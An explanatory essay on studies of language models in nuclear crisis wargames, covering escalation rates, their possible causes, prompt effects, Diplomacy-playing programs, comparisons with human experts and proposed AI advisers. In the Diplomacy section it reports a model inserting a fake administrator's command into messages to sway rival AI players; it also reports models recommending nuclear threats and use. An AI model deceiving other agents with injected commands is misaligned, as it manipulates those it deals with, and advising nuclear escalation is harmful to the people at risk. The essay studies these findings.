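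Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of responses for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Payne's 95% is a share of whole games, so it can't be compared directly with these rates, which are shares of single responses. In Payne's tournament, between about 4% and 11% of choices were at 450 or above. His players escalated more than the benchmark's models, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 95% and 2%. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot explain all of the difference.

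The models often answered the same escalation prompt differently. All five responses to a prompt matched only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader could therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat, then get different advice by asking the same question again.

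Consistency did not guarantee restraint either. Gemini, the most consistent model, had the highest rates of both no escalation (58% of responses) and nuclear use (1.9%).

The models' responses varied greatly by country. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of responses when the model advised North Korea, 20% when it advised Pakistan and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real states have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Models may therefore be applying information about each country from their training data, which is useful in an adviser if that information is accurate.

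The models advised against acquiring nuclear weapons in nearly every response, but Gemini and GLM declined to cooperate on arms control about 70% of the time. The fixed list of options may have caused some of these refusals. When the researchers let the models reject all the listed options in a sample of prompts, the models did so in 14 of 24 arms-control responses and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14.

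The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, and Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know which answers are right. A single multiple-choice question also cannot show how a model behaves after ten turns of threats from a rival. The benchmark's main advantage over Payne's tournament is its size, which let the researchers change one feature of a scenario and measure the effect over thousands of responses.

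### Did the models learn escalation from their training texts?

Panda and Reddie think the models' training data is a likely cause of escalation. The classic works of nuclear strategy, by writers such as Schelling and Herman Kahn, are mostly about threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how a government might accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war. A model trained on these texts would be trained on many examples of escalation and few of restraint.

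Government statements may further skew a model's training data. States that rely on deterrence have good reason to sound more willing to use nuclear weapons than they are. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts rarely appear in the data.

This is plausible, and the models' reasoning in Payne's games resembles the literature. They wrote about credibility, escalation ladders and closing windows of opportunity without detailed instructions to do so. The benchmark's results also fit fairly well, because its models recommended nuclear threats often and nuclear use rarely, as might be expected if they had learned from books about deterrence.

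But training texts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The classics of nuclear strategy are widely available, so most large models were probably trained on much the same ones, yet GLM chose nuclear options almost three times as often as ERNIE. GPT-5.2 had been trained on the same texts in every game, but it was restrained in some and launched nuclear strikes in others. Developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot check how much strategic writing each model was trained on. Panda and Reddie describe their own reasoning as uncertain.

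Later training with human feedback could explain some of the differences between models. Payne suggests that it made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that only severe pressure could overcome that reluctance. Panda and Reddie summarise him as suggesting that human feedback produces escalation, which is nearly the opposite of his view. The 2024 result for GPT-4-Base gives Payne some support, but he cannot test his idea without access to OpenAI's training methods.

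### Did the game push them into it?

Dustin League and William Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks, suspect that the games are more to blame than the models. They ran their own AI wargame about two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players could describe any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson tried three versions:

1. Both players set their own goals. They avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations.
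2. Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations.
3. Red received an explicit goal, which was to settle the dispute on its own terms. The players then used nuclear weapons.

Giving Red a goal apparently caused a nuclear war, while giving it more weapons did not. This fits Payne's tournament, where the scenarios gave both sides strong reasons to win and the rules rewarded the more severe action.

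However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. A game that goes nuclear in 60% of runs, for example, would still have about a 6% chance of not going nuclear in any of three runs. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it had no assigned goals at first and no menu. They admit that they do not know which difference mattered.

Other evidence suggests that a goal alone does not make nuclear use likely. Rivera's team gave each country objectives, and nuclear attacks were still rare. Payne's scenario about watchful allies gave GPT-5.2 strong reasons not to back down, but it played 40 turns against itself without firing a nuclear weapon. A goal probably makes escalation more likely, and how much more may depend on the model.

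A menu could also encourage escalation. Payne's contained ten nuclear options, from signalling to all-out war, and may have led the models to consider actions they would not otherwise have raised. But it also contained eight concessions, and no model chose one. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues offers a rough test, because it let the models suggest something else in a sample of prompts. They did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses, mostly by combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them. Across all four subjects, only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed had a nuclear element. So the menu may have excluded some sensible diplomacy, but it does not seem to have ruled out many very different answers.

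### How much does wording matter?

Jensen and colleagues directly tested the effect of wording by adding sentences stating that the situation threatened the country's survival and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models did not change significantly. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek changed significantly, by 5.4 points.

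These effects are real but small compared with the 21-point difference between North Korea and the United States. Their small size makes it less likely that a few alarming sentences alone explain Payne's results. But his players received much longer scenarios and saw them repeatedly as the crisis got worse, so the effect in a game could be larger.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Touchent was testing whether cultural associations in the training data could strengthen restraint. Because of the atomic bombings of 1945, Japanese texts may discuss nuclear weapons differently from American books on strategy. If this difference explains the result, the finding supports Panda and Reddie's explanation. But switching languages can also change how well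 a model understands a scenario or follows its safety training.

### Can users turn escalation down?

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation with changes that any user could make. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to escalate readily. They ran each setup ten times.

One change lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. The other changes were short additions to the prompt. One summarised research on how escalation happens, another asked the model to think privately about balancing its goals against the risk of provoking its rivals, and a third asked it to think about ways to de-escalate.

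| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Research summary | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Think about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any changes, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per simulation, or about six in total across eight countries and ten simulations. When the model had to think about de-escalation, there were none. The crises still got worse over the 14 days, but the score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

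Elbaum and Panter's results show that some escalation comes from careless use and that a simple fix can help. They conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one small model in one scenario and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A country that gave in to every demand would have earned an excellent score. This matters because GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games encouraged its rivals to escalate, and it lost every game against another model.

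The success of a one-sentence instruction is also slightly worrying, because if a sentence about de-escalation can cut the score by more than half, a sentence about showing resolve might raise it. Whoever writes an adviser's instructions would then have considerable influence over its advice, and the leader who reads that advice might not know it.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

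Any new experiment should use newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 was nine months old when Payne published his results in February 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so all three models he tested are out of date. Most of the models in the benchmark also have successors, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4. The newer models may be more or less inclined to escalate, and the old results don't show which.

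Payne has published his code, so other researchers could change one part of his game at a time. A good experiment would start from a single scenario and vary three things independently:

- whether the players receive a goal or set their own
- whether they choose from a menu or describe their own moves
- whether the game has a deadline, with the rest of the scenario left the same

This gives eight versions of the game. If each model played every version 50 times, it would play 200 games with an assigned goal and 200 without. Researchers could then measure the goal's effect on nuclear use to within about ten percentage points for each model. They could use the same games to measure the effects of the menu and the deadline equally precisely. When players describe their own moves, human judges should rate each move's severity without knowing which version it came from.

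The effect of training texts needs a separate test, because nobody can remove books from a finished model. Researchers could make two copies of a model whose weights are public, then train one further on writing about de-escalation and how wars end, and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. If Panda and Reddie are right, the first copy should use nuclear weapons less often, even when it has a goal and a deadline. If League and Dawson are right, both copies should mostly avoid nuclear war when they have no goal and become much more likely to start one when given a goal.

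The researchers should also repeat some games with a scoring rule that heavily penalises the winner of a nuclear war. If nuclear use then became rare, the original rule would have caused much of the nuclear use in the earlier games. Human teams should play a few of the same games, because a game that also pushes people towards nuclear weapons would be poor evidence that AI models are unusually aggressive.

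## Can AI players stand in for human leaders?

AI players can reproduce some of what people do in a wargame, but nobody has shown that they can stand in for a particular leader in a crisis. Greater skill may not help, because a program that outplays everyone will often make moves that no person would make. Researchers working on the board game Diplomacy made a program that was both strong and fairly human-like, but they needed a large collection of human games, and no such collection exists for nuclear crises. When researchers tested language models in crisis games with human experts, many of the models' moves were plausible, but the models were much worse at showing how one leader differs from another.

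### Strength against likeness

A wargame designer who lets an AI play the enemy has to decide whether it is a practice opponent or a stand-in for a real commander. A practice opponent should find the best moves available, while a stand-in should make the moves the commander would make, including mistakes. For example, a superhuman program might find an effective landing on a beach that every human planner has dismissed. Officers who prepare for that landing may neglect the port that a real enemy would attack.

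Chess shows how far the aim of playing well conflicts with that of playing like a human. The programs that best predicted human chess moves once learned purely by imitation, from about ten million games at each of several skill levels. The strongest of them predicted 53.2% of the moves of fairly good club players, but played worse than those players. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) added a little search to this program. It then played much better and also predicted people slightly better, at 54.3%, presumably because people plan ahead too. When the researchers gave the search still more influence over the choice of move, accuracy fell to 52.4%, so planning makes a model more like a person only up to a point.

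### What self-play missed in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies, although only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

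In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA through self-play, without any human games. It became superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, in which players don't need allies. In the seven-player game, results depended on who the other players were. An agent built from human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did poorly against six agents built from human games. DORA had apparently learned a way of playing that worked well among its own copies but didn't fit how people play.

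This is the problem of multiple equilibria again. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives language as the clearest example. Programs that learned to communicate only by playing one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English, even with more computing power.

### A penalty for departing from human play

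The designers' solution was to reward a program for winning and penalise it for playing unlike a person. They first trained a network to imitate human players. For each position, this network gives a probability for every move, written τ (tau). The program then looks for its own probabilities, π (pi), that maximise

u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here u(π) is the program's expected payoff, given how the others play. D(π, τ) measures how far the program departs from human play, as the average of log(π ÷ τ) over the moves the program makes, so it is zero when π and τ are identical. The weight λ (lambda) sets how heavily departures are penalised. DeepNash's designers used a similar penalty in Stratego, but theirs measured departure from an earlier strategy of the program's own rather than from human play.

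Suppose people in some position support their neighbour 90% of the time and betray it 10% of the time. The program estimates that betrayal is worth 0.1 more, on a scale where winning the game is worth 1. If the program always betrayed, D would be log(1 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.3. The penalty would be 0.23 with λ at 0.1, which is more than the betrayal gains, but only 0.023 with λ at 0.01. The best compromise is to multiply each move's human probability by e^(payoff ÷ λ), then scale the results to add up to 1.

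| Weight λ | How often the program betrays |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 1 | 11% |
| Extremely large | 10%, the same as people |

With λ at zero, the program only maximises its payoff, and at the other extreme it only copies people, including their blunders. Jacob and colleagues tested values in between against 226 human games held out of the training data. With λ at 0.1, their program predicted people's orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people better than the same search without a penalty. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

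In 2022 the researchers combined the penalty with self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. It predicted the other players' moves using a range of weights, treating some players as more calculating than others. After the opening turn, it chose its own moves with a weight of only 0.0001, so it predicted fairly human behaviour from others but played more ruthlessly itself. It might make sense to build an adviser the same way. A stand-in for the enemy would need one of the higher weights, so the version that wins most often would be unsuitable.

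The researchers then held a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA came 32nd, with an average score of 13%, slightly below an equal share of one-seventh. The margins of error were wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus outplays the best people. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is more informative, because both learned by self-play but only Diplodocus was trained to stay close to human play.

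Later in 2022, Meta's Cicero played the full game with negotiation, again after extensive training on human games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary language models can play the full game without special training. It also cites a later analysis that attributes Cicero's success mainly to its strategy and much less to its communication.

The newer approach needs fewer resources, but it drops the part that kept programs' play close to people's. Duffy and colleagues score each model by how well it does against six copies of a small language model, so a high score isn't evidence that the model plays like a human. How aggressively the models played also depended heavily on their instructions. One model left its units in place in 59% of its orders, but in only 24% after the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand aggression. In another experiment,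 a player tried to win over hostile rivals with a trick that a human diplomat would probably have dismissed, inserting a fake administrator's command into its messages. The trick worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest persuasion and shifted the rivals' attitudes more than twice as far.

### How 214 experts and three language models handled the same crisis

The 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues is the most direct comparison of language models with human experts. In its final version, 214 people with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence or academic research played through a simulated crisis in 48 teams. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o handled the same crisis separately. All three models are now old, so the study is better evidence about how to test AI players than about what current ones can do.

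The game was set in 2026. A large number of small Chinese militia vessels had surrounded an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the players advised the US president. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. The game had two moves:

1. The players recommended when the ships should fire and whether to use a new AI-controlled weapon.
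2. The president had used the weapon whatever they recommended, and it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The players now had to plan a response.

The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and whether China wanted to escalate. For each simulated team, a single model received a description of six players, wrote a discussion among them and chose from the same 21 actions as the human teams.

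Overall, the models behaved much like the experts. China's attitude changed the choices of the human teams and all three models, while the weapon's accuracy had no effect on any of them. The crew's training affected only GPT-3.5's choices. The similarity was weaker for individual actions, as the first row of the table shows.

| | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions with no significant difference from people, out of 21 | | 16 | 10 | 9 |
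| Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

The oldest and weakest model matched people on the most actions, so a more capable model is not automatically a better stand-in. But a match means only that the researchers found no significant difference, and with 48 teams they could easily have missed a moderate one. The counts also changed between versions of the study. In an earlier version with 107 experts, Lamparth and colleagues found matches on 13 actions for GPT-3.5 and eight for GPT-4.

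The models still differed from the experts in important ways. On the first move, all three more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o more often let the AI weapon choose targets while a person decided whether to fire. On the second move, all three more often chose to increase weapons production. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalation. It may have given most weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list.

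The table's measure of aggression is rather crude. For the second move, the researchers counted only diplomacy and economic incentives as de-escalatory, so even gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo counted as aggressive. They call this classification subjective and use it only to compare players. By this measure, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were still more likely than people to turn aggressive after a restrained start.

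The models' written discussions were much less realistic than their choices. The simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Longer discussions also led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the human teams.

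Changing the players' described age, gender and profession made no significant difference to any model's choices, and neither did describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. This is probably the study's strongest evidence against using a model as a stand-in for a leader. If a model chooses the same response for a team of pacifists and a team of sociopaths, there is little reason to believe that a paragraph about a foreign president's character would make it act like that president.

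It may partly result from the set-up, since one model was writing for six people at once. Newer models do respond to some descriptions, since their advice in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues depended heavily on the country. But a country's nuclear policy is public and widely discussed, while even leaders themselves may not know how they would behave under pressure.

### An AI Russia in the Arctic

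*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries played the alliance, and ChatGPT played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

The game had five turns. In each, the NATO players had half an hour to agree on a response by majority, and if they failed, the alliance took no action. The designers gave ChatGPT a set of Russian priorities and weights for the institutions that influence Moscow's decisions, with the largest for Putin's regime. Their instructions also penalised escalation according to the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. A gamemaster checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite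 them. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged how plausible the AI's play had been.

They thought it did several things well. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block them, protested at the United Nations and stopped exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression. This divided the NATO players, since some wanted to keep pressing and others feared losing the public argument. The attachés recognised the mix of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable operations from real Russian behaviour.

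The specialists mainly complained that the AI's Russia was too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat or did anything disproportionate, and it never tried the direct contact between leaders that Moscow has used in real crises. One specialist observed that Russia often treats escalation as a repeated game of chicken, which the AI hardly did. It increased pressure in small, predictable steps whatever NATO did. The state it ran also had no corruption, delays or garbled reports. It once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no obvious Russian aim.

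The AI also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform by citing a maritime safety convention that does not provide for such zones, as the Latvian attaché pointed out. A real government might make a false legal claim on purpose, but the players could not tell whether this one was a tactic or a mistake, because the AI's explanations mostly described what a move achieved, not why the AI had chosen it.

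Wolfe attributes much of the AI's caution to its instructions, which rewarded caution, and some to the model's training. The scenarios and rules in Payne's tournament encouraged escalation, and most of his games went nuclear, whereas this AI was penalized for escalation and never even made a nuclear threat. The models and situations also differed, so the contrast can't be attributed to the instructions alone. Still, officers who trained regularly against the Arctic version could come to believe, because of a penalty its designers wrote, that Russia reliably stays below the threshold of war.

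Wolfe suggests adding a profile of the leader, with triggers such as humiliation that would make the AI take more risks. This would probably produce a more convincing Putin. But like RAND's Ivans, the AI would reflect its designers' theory of the leader, and a specialist who shared that theory would naturally find it realistic. The test also had no human team playing Russia for comparison, and the judges knew they were assessing an AI. The test is decent evidence that an AI can challenge officers in a wargame, but it can't show how closely the AI's choices resemble Moscow's, which Wolfe concedes is inherently hard to check.

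### What people learn by playing

Panda and Reddie think that researchers who pit AI models against each other and call it wargaming are making a category error by treating a wargame as a search for the best strategy, when its purpose is to study how people think under pressure. Human players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that they may never mention in an interview. A game can reveal which intelligence reports they ignore, or whether working in a team makes them more aggressive. A game between two language models can only tell us about language models, and it may not tell us much about them, since nobody can see clearly why a model chose as it did.

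This is right about the games that models have played so far, but "category error" makes the problem sound more permanent than it is. The chess and Diplomacy programs are models too, and their moves are evidence about people because researchers checked them against people's moves. Human wargamers are also stand-ins, as when an academic plays a president. But experts share a good deal with the leaders they represent, such as a fear of death and a career in similar institutions, whereas researchers have to show by testing that a language model resembles a leader.

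Panda and Reddie's argument is harder to rebut when the players are the ones who need to learn. In June 1983, senior American officials and officers played Proud Prophet, a secret wargame that used real war plans. Paul Bracken, who took part and later worked with Davis on AI for wargames, described it in his book *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). The American side tried ideas that were then in favour, including limited nuclear strikes meant to persuade Moscow to stop fighting. The Soviet team saw the strikes as an attack and responded with a much larger one. The first exchanges of the imagined war killed about half a billion people.

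The players had followed existing strategy and seen the results. Bracken credits the game with turning officials away from loose talk about limited nuclear war. That is plausible, but it rests largely on one participant's account, and other events of 1983 could also have changed their minds. Americans played the Soviet side, so the game did not prove how Moscow would have reacted, and a second run might have gone differently.

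Even so, the officials learned something about their own plans that they could not have learned in the same way from a simulation between two AI players. A program might well have found the same path to disaster, but the officials would have read about it in a report, along with the reasons to doubt the program, instead of having to give the orders themselves. This is a reason to have people play the leaders, though an AI could still play the enemy. In the Arctic game, a language model played Russia, but the attachés still had to make their own decisions and discovered disagreements within the alliance.

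### What calibration would require

Wargames with human players are scarce, so AI players could be useful even to researchers who care only about how people behave. Lamparth and colleagues spread 48 teams over eight versions of their scenario, about six for each. If three of six teams choose a blockade, the true share among all such teams could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Recruiting hundreds more experts would be slow and expensive. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that language models could make wargames far cheaper to repeat, letting governments try more scenarios and more ways to avoid accidental escalation.

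Running a model many times does not remove its errors, however. For example, it might choose a blockade 15 percentage points more often than people do. To correct for this, researchers would need to run the model on games that people have played, measure the average gap and adjust the results from the larger set of model-played games.

How much this helps depends on r, the correlation between the model's predictions and what individual human teams do. If r is 0, the predictions are no help in working out which teams will choose the action, and if r is 1, they track the teams' choices perfectly. With n human teams and unlimited AI games, the best correction of this kind gives an estimate as precise as one from n ÷ (1 − r²) human teams.

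| Correlation r | 48 human teams are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48 teams |
| 0.5 | 64 teams |
| 0.9 | About 250 teams |

The pacifists and sociopaths matter here because a model cannot predict why two teams facing the same scenario choose differently if its choices do not depend on who is on the team. Within that scenario, r will be close to zero, and even unlimited AI games will add almost nothing to the 48 human ones. Such a model could still help researchers guess how people would respond to scenarios that no human team has played, but only if it had already predicted human choices well in several scenarios that people have played.

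A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, when it gives an action a 10% chance, people should take that action about one time in ten. Researchers would need about 140 human games to measure a 10% rate to within five percentage points. Calibration is even harder to check for nuclear use. Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games that Pauly studied, which is consistent with a true rate of anything from about 1% to 25%. Estimates of 3% and 20% would both fit that record, but they would give a president very different impressions of the risk.

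Designers could build such a player with the Diplomacy method. They would train a model on human crisis games, add some planning, and choose the λ that best predicts games held back from training. But they would need enough human games to learn from. For *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a model of human play on more than 150,000 games, all with the same map and rules. Crisis games number in the dozens or hundreds, and nearly every one has a different scenario. Language models may need far fewer examples, since they have already been trained on a great deal of text about human behaviour. Designers could test this by having the models predict what new teams of experts would do in a scenario the models had never seen.

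Even a model that passed would be calibrated to the kind of people who had played. Most of the experts in the 2024 study had an American perspective, and Russian or Chinese leaders are unlikely to provide training data to the Pentagon. Western specialists would play them instead, as they did in Proud Prophet. The AI would then learn to predict what those specialists think Moscow or Beijing would do, and would repeat any mistakes they share.

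## Could an AI adviser tell leaders whether a crisis can be managed?

An AI adviser could help leaders find ways a crisis might escalate or end, but nobody could properly check its estimate of the chance of nuclear war. A program can play a crisis thousands of times and find moves and misunderstandings that would not come up in a handful of human games. But playing more games cannot show how often real crises lead to nuclear war. No crisis between nuclear-armed states has led to one, and there have been too few such crises to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

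### What makes a crisis manageable?

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) calls a crisis controllable if leaders consciously decide on each step of escalation. A controllable crisis can still end in nuclear war, because a leader may choose it. The danger also depends on whether either side sees an advantage in using nuclear weapons first. Combining these two factors gives four kinds of crisis.

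| | Little to gain from using nuclear weapons first | Much to gain from using them first |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders can control escalation | Lowest risk (India and China at Doklam, 2017) | Moderate risk, from deliberate use (India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999) |
| Leaders may lose control | Moderate risk, from uncontrolled escalation (Cuba, 1962) | Highest risk (a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea) |

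Leaders' control over a crisis depends partly on whether they can talk to each other reliably, understand each other's red lines and keep firm command of their own nuclear weapons. They have less control if conventional attacks might hit nuclear forces. Intelligence officers can answer some of these questions without AI. Simulated play is more useful for five tasks: listing the paths to war, predicting the opponent's reply, finding ways out of the crisis, noticing misread signals and estimating the chance of losing control.

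Most of this is still a proposal. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving AI for nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But planners and intelligence analysts also have to think about escalation, so an AI adviser that they use could begin to influence nuclear decisions without being part of the nuclear command system.

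### Listing the paths to war

RAND attempted this in the 1980s, without modern AI. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) first wrote short stories in which a leader plausibly decides to launch a large nuclear attack, drawing on history, fiction, wargames and people who worked in nuclear planning. He then compared the stories with psychological research on bad decisions and arranged them in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes.

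In most of these stories, the leader is desperate and doesn't expect to profit from the war. The leader may believe that total war is inevitable, that the enemy is about to strike, or that striking second would be much worse than striking first. Davis calls these "dangerous ideas" because people under stress can believe them even when they are false. He suggests preparing displays in advance to counter them. For example, a display might show a leader tempted to strike first that the country would still suffer devastating retaliation.

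A program can write and play out far more crisis scenarios than one researcher can. If a path to war appears in 1% of games, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 4% in four games and about 95% in 300. This is probably the best argument for repeated simulation, because a rare path could still be disastrous.

Leo Keay has tried something like this with a language model, as he describes in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. His scenarios include a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030, and one in 2035 that also involves Russia. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and has it weigh escalation against restraint. He repeats this hundreds of times under varying conditions to see how often different outcomes occur.

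In these simulations, a side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the war in the region, rather than when its state was about to collapse. The strikes were usually limited. Decisive victories were rare, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage. These results are less alarming than those from Payne's tournament, but Keay's article gives no rates, so the two are hard to compare.

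Keay also reached similar conclusions about first use from exercises with human players. This agreement is somewhat encouraging, but he had given the model lessons from wargames, so it may partly have repeated what people had already concluded. A stronger test would compare the model's results with those of exercises that were not in the material it was given.

The starting point of a simulation can also decide its result. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of a game that China always wins because it starts fully mobilised while American forces are out of position. AI can easily write many different openings, which would do more to reveal new paths a crisis could take than replaying a single one. The simulations would still miss any path the model doesn't generate, so finding no dangerous paths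 would not prove that a crisis is safe.

### Predicting the opponent's reply

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues for using AI to predict how an enemy would respond. Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. He opposes letting a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but wants the Pentagon to model Chinese leaders, their aims, their forces and how much they think is at stake. The model would estimate how they would be likely to respond to different American strikes.

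Peters illustrates the model's output with invented numbers. If the United States destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons, the model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Under his proposal, commanders would treat the results as one input among others. They could also compare several possible strikes, which would be hard for a human staff to do consistently in a hurry.

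The weak point is the model of the Chinese leadership. Drawing on three decades of modelling leaders from the Soviet Union to al Qaeda, Davis (2016) warns in *Simple Culture-Informed Models of the Adversary* that best estimates of an adversary's thinking have often been wrong. In *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict*, Davis and Arquilla (1991) recommend keeping at least two models of the opponent throughout the analysis and the decision.

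A second model can change the advice. Suppose leaders are choosing between two strikes and are 80% sure that the opponent is cautious. The table gives the chance of a nuclear reply.

| | Cautious opponent | Opponent afraid of losing its nuclear forces | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike A | 2% | 30% | 7.6% |
| Strike B | 5% | 5% | 5% |

An adviser that considered only the best estimate, that the opponent is cautious, would call Strike A safer. If it considered both kinds of opponent, it would call Strike B safer unless leaders were more than 89% sure that the opponent was cautious. In a real crisis the numbers in the table would be guesses, but leaders would still learn from the exercise to ask their intelligence services how likely the opponent is to be cautious.

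The opponent may also be wrong about what is happening. Davis and Bracken want AI to help players understand how an adversary with incomplete or mistaken information might see a conflict and calculate its next move. In the Hainan example, one simulated leadership might wrongly believe the strike was the start of an attack on its nuclear submarines. Users would need to see why each simulated opponent acts as it does in order to tell a plausible misunderstanding from a fault in the program. Wolfe also considers this essential for a credible AI adversary.

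### Finding exits

An adviser could also look for ways to limit a conflict or end it. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of conventional force in nuclear crises, describes four limits that reduce the risk of escalation. A government can restrict where it fights, which targets it attacks, how many forces it uses and how long the operation lasts. An adviser could check a plan against these limits and flag, for example, that a radar on the target list also warns the enemy of nuclear attacks, or that an operation planned for two days would probably take ten.

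The AI could then search for a version of the plan that stayed within the limits and still worked. *Threading the Needle* predicts that such plans will be hard to find, because the limits that make an operation safer also make it less likely to succeed. This difficulty is a good reason to search through thousands of variations. The study also advises American leaders to prepare such plans in peacetime, when officers would have time to review an AI's suggestions carefully.

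Repeated play could test diplomatic offers too. A program might make the same offer publicly, privately and through a mediator, and try each version on several simulated opponents. The results would depend heavily on how willing those opponents were to compromise. None of the models in Payne's tournament made a concession, so they would make almost any offer look useless.

### Noticing misread signals

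In *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS describes two games it ran in early 2023 to test how people in a crisis respond to a rival's AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised an invented country, Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. Some players received information about Purple's AI capabilities, while others knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. Purple followed a script that became more aggressive over three rounds, ending with conventional strikes on Green's warning radars, satellites and bomber bases.

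Players wanted more surveillance of Purple, but they saw that Purple's warning software might mistake it for preparation for an attack. An AI adviser could test that worry before the aircraft took off. It would give a simulated Purple only the information the real one had, then simulate the next few days many times, varying Purple's beliefs about Green's intentions. If the simulated Purple often prepared for war, Green could explain the flights in advance or keep them further away.

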